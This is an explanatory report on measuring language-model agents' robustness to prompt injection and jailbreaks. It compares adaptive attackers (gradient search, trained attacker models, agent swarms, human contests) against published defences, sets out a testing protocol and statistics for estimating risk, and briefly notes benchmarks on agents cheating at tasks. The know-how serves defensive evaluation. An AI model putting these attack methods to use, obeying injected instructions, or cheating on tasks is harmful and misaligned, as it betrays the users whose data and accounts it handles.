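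Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker is GCG, the token search described earlier. The team considers such attacks unreliable on text and used it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that makes five attempts in a row, seeing the response and a score after each, and then trains on the results of many such sessions.
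- The search attacker keeps a pool of promising attacks. One language model writes variations on them, and another rates how close each came to working. It could make 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team ran the attacker it thought most likely to succeed rather than all four. It also gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defence's paper. This partly automates the work of fitting an attack to a defence, which Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do, although people still had to design a suitable score for each defence.

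### The same defences under static and adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues ran both the search attacker and AgentDojo's standard attack template on the same 80 scenarios, which allows a direct comparison with static testing. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded. Utility is the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the system completed when using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

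| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
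| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added a useless filter to that model and ran the static test would see a perfect score and might credit the filter. The search attacker broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios, and half of its successes took 58 queries or fewer.

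Some defences did help. Spotlighting reduced the search attacker's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without lowering utility. But results varied a lot between runs of the search, and the team made only one run per scenario, so some of that reduction may be chance. PIGuard was the hardest defence to beat on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it stopped the agent from finishing about half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do.

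Nasr and colleagues left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text. If the email assistant has already decided to call only the summary and calendar tools, even a skilled attacker's message can't make it forward a code. Such designs suit a limited range of tasks, because an assistant often needs to read a message before it can choose what to do.

### People against automated attackers

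People and the search attacker both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them after 800 queries. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries.

The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could attempt each scenario while the search attacker had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75%. The search attacker beat the other two, so it was about as good as a strong individual but worse than the group as a whole.

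That result is from 2025. Since then, OpenAI's GPT-Red has succeeded in far more scenarios than people did on a replica of the IPI Arena. People's attacks from the original contest rarely work on recent Gemini models, so a developer who tested only with those attacks could easily conclude that prompt injection was nearly solved.

### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

Kurakin and colleagues tested that conclusion in November 2026. They built 100 synthetic scenarios from 249 simulated tools in 53 domains, such as tutoring, banking and recipes. In one, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record blood-pressure readings in a health tracker. The attacker can insert text only into the last tool result the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent next calls the health tracker with almost exactly the values the attacker wants.

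Because the goal is harmless, a model's ability to recognise danger doesn't help here. Harmless steps can still add up to a harmful result. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they are a ransomware attack.

The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight pairs. Each agent can test 20 attacks on the defender, for a total of up to 320 queries per scenario. The agents start from a list of strategies that worked on an older version of Gemini, post notes for each other, and read a ranking of the best attempts so far. They get partial credit for near misses, such as a call to the right tool with the wrong values, so they can tell when they are getting closer.

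The table gives the share of scenarios in which each defender resisted every attack. The model named at the top of each column ran the attacking agents.

| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
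| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Argon was the most robust model tested, but its result depended heavily on the attacker's query budget. The attacker broke 13 scenarios in 150 queries and 34 in 320, so roughly doubling the budget more than doubled the number of failures. These two figures show no sign that the attacker's success was levelling off.

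The attacker model's capability mattered at least as much. Averaged over the seven defenders, resistance at 150 queries was 42% against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 23% against Argon. The three Flash models were about equally good at attacking, so most of the drop came from the switch to Argon. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon's agents moved to promising strategies sooner and were better at making the planted tool call look like a necessary part of the user's task.

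A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers on Claude Haiku 5.5, and none broke more than 6 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, compared with 4 for a single fixed template. Haiku 5.5 may be very robust, or the attackers may have been too weak. They used open-weight models with 35 billion parameters or fewer, and the weaker attackers in Google's study also broke almost nothing on Argon. The two OpenAI models in *Climbing the Hill* looked unbreakable until the attacker was better trained.

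Learning from one scenario to the next can also help the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues had Argon's agents start with an empty list of strategies and add to it after each success. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance at 150 queries was then 5%, compared with 34% when the agents used the prepared list without updating it. Argon's own resistance was measured against attackers with a fixed list, so the figures may overstate its resistance to an attacker who targets many users and remembers what worked.

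### Objections and replies

Attackers can often do well without all the knowledge these tests give them. One complaint about the tests is that real attackers know much less. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker knows both the user's request and the exact action the agent must take, and they accept that their results don't estimate the risk from real attackers. But Nasr and colleagues' search attacker succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence, and in 95% with it. The people in their contest weren't told that a defence might be present, and they still got past every defence they faced. A developer who assumes that attackers are ignorant is also relying on a secret that a leak or published paper could reveal.

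The budgets can also seem unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how much work it takes to break. They don't consider a defence secure if an attacker can beat it with a day's use of a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. Their search attacker needed far less than that, with a median of 13 to 110 queries to a first success, depending on the combination of model and defence. The objection is stronger for a model like Argon, for which a limit of 150 queries instead of 320 would prevent most of the successes. It is a good reason to report results at several budgets, but not to test only at a small one.

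Many teams keep their attackers private because of the risk of misuse, so independent researchers can't check the results or apply the same attacker to next year's model. Kurakin and colleagues named only one adaptive attacker that others could run, Siren, which broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Damianakis and Psounis found three stronger attackers with public code and released their own. Yin and colleagues report that one of the three, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, broke 47.3% of scenarios on GPT-6-Luna in ten tries without any training on that model. A developer with a private attacker can also run a public one, so that outsiders can check at least one result.

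In a deployed product, monitoring might catch the attacker long before the 300th attempt. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that every failed attempt is a chance to get caught. But the attacker can rehearse on their own account, or on their own copy if the model is open-weight, and send the victim only the finished email. GPT-Red similarly practised on a simulated vending machine before attacking the real one. A provider may still notice hundreds of rehearsals on its own service. A developer who wants to count that as a defence should include the monitoring in the test and end the attack when the monitor would have blocked the account.

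Google's study tested the Gemini models without the safety classifiers and other protections that Google normally puts around them, so the results describe the models and not the products. In a smaller trial with those protections on, the swarm used a weaker attacker model and still broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. That trial used different scenarios and a different budget from the main tests, so it doesn't show how much the protections help.

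The researchers also work for the company whose model came first. They included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so that model is only the most robust of the seven tested. However, the attackers' starting strategies came from attacks on Gemini, which if anything should have put Gemini at a disadvantage. The wide gap between Argon and the open-weight models is probably real, but an independent team should repeat the test before anyone uses it to rank developers.

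### A test protocol

These results suggest a procedure for testing the email assistant:

1. Write down the threat model before the test starts. The assistant's attacker wants a password-reset code and can send 50 messages. Add some harmless goals too, such as marking a message as read.

2. Tell the attacker how the defence works. People can read a description of the filter and the training, and an attacker model can have the same description in its prompt. A second run without this information shows how much protection depends on secrecy.

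3. Fix the budget in advance and report results at several points, such as 1, 10 and 50 messages. Then continue well past 50 to see whether successes are still rising. Report computing power as well as queries, because attackers differ greatly in how much they use. In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, the compute for 529 attempts per scenario with their own attacker was enough for only 32 with another. State whether the attacker could carry lessons from one scenario to the next.

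4. Use several kinds of attacker. The stored attack set is a quick way to find obvious failures. After that, run a search, a trained attacker model and, if possible, skilled people, and count a scenario as broken if any of them breaks it. The attacker models should be at least as capable as the best ones available to real attackers. Record technique coverage too, since four attackers that all rely on the same trick are little better than one.

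5. Check that a stronger attacker never does worse. Someone who knows the filter should succeed at least as often as someone who doesn't, and an adaptive attacker should break every scenario that the stored attacks break. If not, improve the attacker before trusting the result. Google's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which an attacker limited to fake conversation turns beat an unrestricted one, would have failed this check. As with images, passing doesn't prove that the search was thorough.

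6. Measure utility with and without attacks, using the same version and settings of the assistant as in the attack test. Also ask the assistant to carry out each of the attacker's tasks as an ordinary user request. Damianakis and Psounis did this up to 50 times per task to find out which ones the model could complete at all. If the assistant can't forward an email even when its user asks, its failure to do so for an attacker is no evidence of robustness.

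7. Have people read the successful attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' work, an attacker learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating the target phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but revealed little about the defence. The team checked all its reported successes by hand for this reason.

8. Keep a private set of scenarios that nobody uses for training or for tuning the filter. Once the developer trains on an attack found in one of them, that scenario belongs in the training set and needs a replacement. An outside evaluator can hold a second private set, so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on the developer's own figures.

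## Turning attack counts into an estimate of risk

Testing the email assistant produces a count, such as 5 successful attacks in 10,000 attempts. To estimate risk from that count, a developer needs to know which scenarios the successful attacks came from and how many attempts an attacker will make. The count may also be misleading because the sample was small or the judge made mistakes.

### Repeated attempts

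If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Wallace and colleagues report that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Even at that low rate, 1,000 attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one success.

That calculation treats every scenario as equally vulnerable, but the 0.05% is an average. Two assistants could have the same average even if attacks succeed 0.05% of the time in every scenario on one, and 5% of the time in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest on the other. The table shows the share of scenarios an attacker would break.

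| Attempts per scenario | Equal vulnerability | Concentrated vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.0% |

An attacker who can keep trying for one particular person's password-reset code would much prefer the assistant with equal vulnerability, but one who will take anyone's code has no reason to prefer either. If the attacker sends one email to each of a million users, and each inbox is a separate scenario, about 500 emails succeed against either assistant. That is 0.05% of a million when vulnerability is equal, and 5% of the 10,000 vulnerable inboxes when it is not. The average success rate is therefore enough to estimate the harm from a mass mailing, but not from a persistent attack on one person.

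For a given average, the formula gives the largest share of scenarios that repeated attempts can break if each scenario's chance of success stays constant. An attacker who learns from failures can break more. The agent swarm built by Kurakin and colleagues broke 13 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries and 34 within 320. If the chances had stayed constant, we would expect at most about 28 within 320 queries, because the easy scenarios tend to break first. The agents may have improved as they went, but the excess is small enough that it could be luck.

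### Why measured rates rise more slowly than the formula

Anthropic has published prompt-injection results for several of its models at more than one number of attempts, using benchmarks from Gray Swan. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for the other models come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and use a different benchmark.

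| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The measured rate is always lower than the formula's, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to break than others. The chance of surviving $k$ attempts shrinks exponentially in a single scenario, but across many scenarios the easy ones break early and leave the hard ones, so the share still unbroken shrinks more and more slowly.

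Suppose half the scenarios break after about 10 attempts, a quarter after about 100, an eighth after about 1,000, and so on. Every tenfold increase in attempts then halves the share still unbroken. This is a power law, in which multiplying the attempts by a fixed factor always multiplies the unbroken share by another fixed factor. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario. If the share of scenarios with $p$ below a small value $x$ is about $c\,x^b$, the share still unbroken after many attempts is about

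$$c\,\Gamma(1+b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant here. A small $b$ means that many scenarios are very hard to break, so success rises slowly. In the halving example $b$ is 0.30.

Power laws of this kind appeared in jailbreak research in 2024. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues showed that the share of harmful requests that broke a model grew predictably with the number of attempts.

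The unbroken share for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100. If it fell by the same proportion with another tenfold increase, about 21% would remain after 1,000. But two points can't confirm a power law, and the curve would flatten if some scenarios were impossible to break.

A single published score doesn't allow even this rough extrapolation. VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison, *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, lists Anthropic's results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, but only one score from OpenAI, for known attacks.

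### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at the larger scale from the smaller test. Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A jailbreak that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks unsuccessful in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%.

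The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the test.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of each query's rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score belongs to a one-in-a-thousand query.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

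The choice of score comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the straight line is equivalent to

$$-\log Q(n)=A\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where $A$ and $\gamma$ are constants from the fit. Suppose the one-in-a-hundred query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the one-in-a-thousand query has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so it should halve again with each tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the one-in-10,000 query and $10^{-1}$ for the one-in-100,000 query. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures, but 100,000 queries would probably include one that works about a tenth of the time.

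A probability of $10^{-8}$ is too small to measure by collecting answers, so in most of their experiments on misuse, Jones and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and checked the forecasts on larger samples. The table shows the typical factor by which a forecast was wrong. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

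| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 20 | 300 |

A minority of very bad forecasts raises the average error to a factor of 50, but 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

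The errors were smaller in a more realistic trial, in which the team collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. The typical error for the highest probability was a factor of about 1.5. However, the probabilities were much larger, which makes them easier to forecast.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two attacker models should get a fixed amount of compute. They chose correctly 63% of the time, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. They were right 79% of the time when the choice mattered most, with results differing by more than a factor of 100.

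The main limitation is that the test queries and the later queries must come from the same source. For the email assistant, a developer could use 1,000 generated attack emails to forecast how the worst of 100,000 similar emails would do. The forecast would not cover a stranger who invents a new kind of attack or revises an email after each failure. The method also depends on only ten queries, so a different random sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousand times the test size, far short of billions of queries.

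### Zero successes and clustered attempts

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a rate above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of $n$ failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives approximately

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The upper bound on the success rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%. A tester would need about 6,000 independent attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%.

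The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. None of FAR.AI's 1,000 randomly assembled attacks was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks should be universal jailbreaks on either model. But random attacks can be a poor guide to skilled ones. On Grok 4.5, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports 63 universal jailbreaks from the 1,000 random attacks and 385 from an expert-guided search of 500 attacks.

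The calculation also requires independent attempts, but attempts in the same scenario often succeed or fail together. The earlier test of the email assistant had 50 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. If all 100 successes came from two scenarios, treating the 5,000 attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 2.4% for the success rate. But the test then contains only 100 independent results, two of them successes, so the interval should be roughly 0.2% to 7%.

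Most tests are less extreme. If $m$ is the number of attempts per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario, $n$ attempts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 attempts are worth about 460. Adding scenarios therefore usually improves the estimate more than adding attempts to existing scenarios. A tester who doesn't know the correlation can resample whole scenarios at random many times and see how much the result varies.

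Clustering also affects how to read very low scores. Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks averages results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each variant of a scenario runs five times and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would get the same score.

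### A judge that is wrong 1% of the time

Suppose that 0.1% of attacks on the email assistant really succeed. The judge recognises all of them, but also counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. In 100,000 attempts:

| | Attempts | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 100 |
| Real failures | 99,900 | 999 |

The reported rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.05%, the reported rate falls only from 1.10% to 1.05%, so the improvement is hard to see.

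Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If no attack succeeded, but the judge made independent errors at this rate, 63% of scenarios would have at least one false success after 100 attempts.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result. If the judge recognises a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, and the reported rate is $r$, the true rate is

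$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

This works badly when successes are rare, because a small error in $f$ can be larger than the success rate itself. If people check 1,000 failed attacks and find that the judge accepted ten, $f$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. That range spans 1.3 percentage points, which is 13 times the true rate of 0.1% that the developer is trying to measure.

Having people read all 1,099 supposed successes is more reliable, but it doesn't recover successes that the judge missed. If the judge missed 20 of the 100, a reader would have to look through about 5,000 rejected attacks to find each one.

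Another remedy is to require an attack to succeed more than once. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in every test case for that behaviour and passed a panel of judges. With three test cases, a 1% false-positive rate falls to one in a million if the errors are independent, but they may not be, because wording that misleads a judge once may do so again. The rule also excludes unreliable attacks that could still do harm. An attack that works 30% of the time would pass all three cases only 2.7% of the time.

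### Two sets of figures for Gemini 4 Argon

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company takes attacks from its public competitions and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. However, it has developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

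iAfrica reports that attackers using prompt injection compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest figure on the tracker, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, the highest. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the 15 attacks were different from one another.

The agent swarm's larger number of attempts could account for the whole difference between its success rates on Argon and the tracker's much lower one. A success rate of 2.3% in 15 independent attempts implies about 0.16% per attempt. At that rate, the formula gives 21% after 150 attempts and 39% after 320, both higher than the swarm achieved with the same number of attempts.

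That doesn't mean the two tests confirm each other, because several other things differ:

- **Attacker.** The tracker's attacks come from people, while the swarm wrote new ones for each scenario and revised them. What the swarm could see also mattered. Running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, it broke no scenarios on Argon within 150 queries, but it broke eight when it could read Argon's private reasoning.
- **Scenario.** Argon's ability to recognise danger was little help against the swarm's harmless goals, but it should help more when an attack asks for something obviously harmful.
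- **Test of success.** The swarm had to produce almost exactly the right tool call. This rule makes false successes unlikely, but can miss a call that does the same harm in different words. In Gray Swan's IPI Arena, an attack counted only if the agent hid the harmful action from the user.

Some of these differences would raise the swarm's success rate and others would lower it, so nobody can convert one result into the other. Placing Argon's 34% below another model's score on the tracker would be meaningless.

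Even figures with the same description may not be comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark in July, slightly better than Argon's 2.3%. In December, iAfrica placed Anthropic's models close behind Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 2.5%. If Opus 5 was among them, its score had risen without any change to the model, perhaps because Gray Swan had changed the attacks or the settings.

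The difference between Argon and Carbon is also too small to matter much. Distinguishing 2.3% from 2.5% with 95% confidence would take about 45,000 independent cases per model. The swarm's results are uncertain too, since 34 successes in 100 scenarios are compatible with a true rate from 25% to 44%.

The ranking of models by attack success rate can change with the kind of attack. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested jailbreaks on 15 models from five companies, first with single prompts and then with attacks over several turns. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate on Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest of all the models, about 8%, over several turns.

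The nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks came from about 1,400 conversations, or roughly 93 per model, so small differences between models may be chance. The change for Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be chance. Turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88% to about half that, so a ranking can also depend on which version of a model the tester runs.

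## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from scale

A larger budget lets a developer train on more attacks and lets an attacker search longer for one that works. To find out which of them gains more from spending, researchers have to vary both budgets. The scaling law for image classifiers doesn't show which side gains more, because it describes attacks of a fixed strength.

### Model size and attack compute

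Howe and colleagues did this with two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Pythia dates from 2023 and performs poorly by current standards, but its models share a design and training data, which makes different sizes easy to compare.

The team mostly used the models as classifiers because a classifier's mistakes are clear. The six classification tasks were to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords matched, and find the longer of two words. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 would refuse harmful requests. ASR here is the share of inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack but not after it.

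In the main tests, three attacks each added a string of tokens to the end of the input. The simplest tried random strings until one worked or the budget ran out. GCG used the model's gradients to choose the tokens. BEAST built its string one token at a time and kept the seven best candidates at each step.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 classifiers were just as inconsistent. Larger Qwen2.5 models were better at resisting harmful requests, but those versions had already had safety training.

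Attack compute had a much steadier effect. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=B\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $B$ and $a$ are constants for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. If $a$ were 0.5, a hundred times the compute would multiply the odds by ten and raise a success rate of 2% to about 17%. Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so extra compute helped the attacker less.

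### Attack cost plotted against defence cost

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they generated 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

To compare the two sides, they plotted the compute spent on adversarial training along the horizontal axis and the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate up the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means

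$$A\propto D^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attack compute and $D$ the defence compute. With a slope of 1, doubling the training doubles the cost of the attack, and neither side gains if both double their budgets. For Pythia on the spam task, the slope was below 1 at every model size. If it were 0.5, for instance, four times as much training would only double the cost of the attack. An attacker who also had four times as much compute would then succeed more than 2% of the time.

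For a model of any given size, the attacker gained more from extra compute than the defender did. But the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, which means that attacking them takes more compute for a given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, though this is a long extrapolation from models of up to 12 billion parameters that sort email.

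A slope compares rates of growth, not total compute. The developer runs adversarial training once and it protects the model on every input, while the attacker in these tests had to run a new attack for each input. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut the success rate of one GCG attack from 50% to under 10%. That attack used a tenth as much compute on a single email as the developer used for all the adversarial training. An attacker would do better with one string that works on many emails, which these experiments didn't look for.

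The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training. Training against GCG did protect models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. Larger models also kept most of their resistance when the attacker inserted the GCG string nine-tenths of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI reasoning models, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They didn't train the models on the attacks or give them information about the attacks in advance.

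In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt where the attacker could write. The attacker wanted it to answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Some attacks filled the section with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used a second model to revise the attack text after each failure. More attack effort raised the success rate, but for any fixed effort the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes the rate rose first, probably because a model that barely reasoned couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either. With longer reasoning, instructions planted in a web page also stopped working in most settings.

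Longer reasoning helped much less against jailbreaks. In one test, the attacker model nearly always found a successful wording within a few tries, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules, which a model can't resolve by reasoning. For example, when they reworded a request for help with plagiarism as a question about how people used to get away with it, the judge counted the answer as harmful, although the team found nothing illegal in it.

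The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried them on the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

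People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The results for the middle three levels are too close to tell apart with so few prompts. Doubling the number of attempts needed is useful, but an automated attacker can easily make another eleven.

Reasoning also gives attackers something new to target. Prompting o1-mini to think less made it easier to attack. At every level but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in typical runs, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Developers can monitor for unusually short or long reasoning.

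*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can make smaller open models more robust, including versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. But if the attacker can see the intermediate steps, robustness consistently falls as reasoning gets longer. A plausible reason is that each extra step gives the model another chance to write something that its final answer would leave out.

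*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps a model follow its security rules on attacked inputs only when the parts of those inputs resemble its training data. Even light fine-tuning on attacked data should then make later reasoning more effective. If that is right, longer reasoning can't replace adversarial training, and a developer benefits most from using both.

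### The Go experiments

In 2023 researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group, a danger that people can easily learn to see. The attacker was so weak that amateurs could beat it. Go had looked like an easy place to achieve robustness because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and resisting attacks is part of playing well.

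Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack:

- KataGo's developer had started some of the program's training games from positions taken from the attack.
- The team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.
- The team trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design.

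They then trained new attackers against each defended program. Each row of the table describes a different attacker.

| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | Variant of the cyclic attack | 92% |
| Training on attack positions | New trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attack | 81% |
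| Different network | Variant of the cyclic attack | 78% |

The attackers in the first three rows used less than a tenth of the compute that went into training their targets. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers, so the training had worked against every attack it included, but it hadn't taught the program to recognize endangered rings in general.

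Giving KataGo more time to search before each move helped it resist attack, much as longer reasoning helps a language model. The attacker in the third row won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games against the same version of KataGo at 65,536 positions per move. Training that attacker took 26% as much compute as training its target.

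KataGo's developer added examples of the new attacks to its training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which beat the May version in 56% of games, again at 65,536 positions per move.

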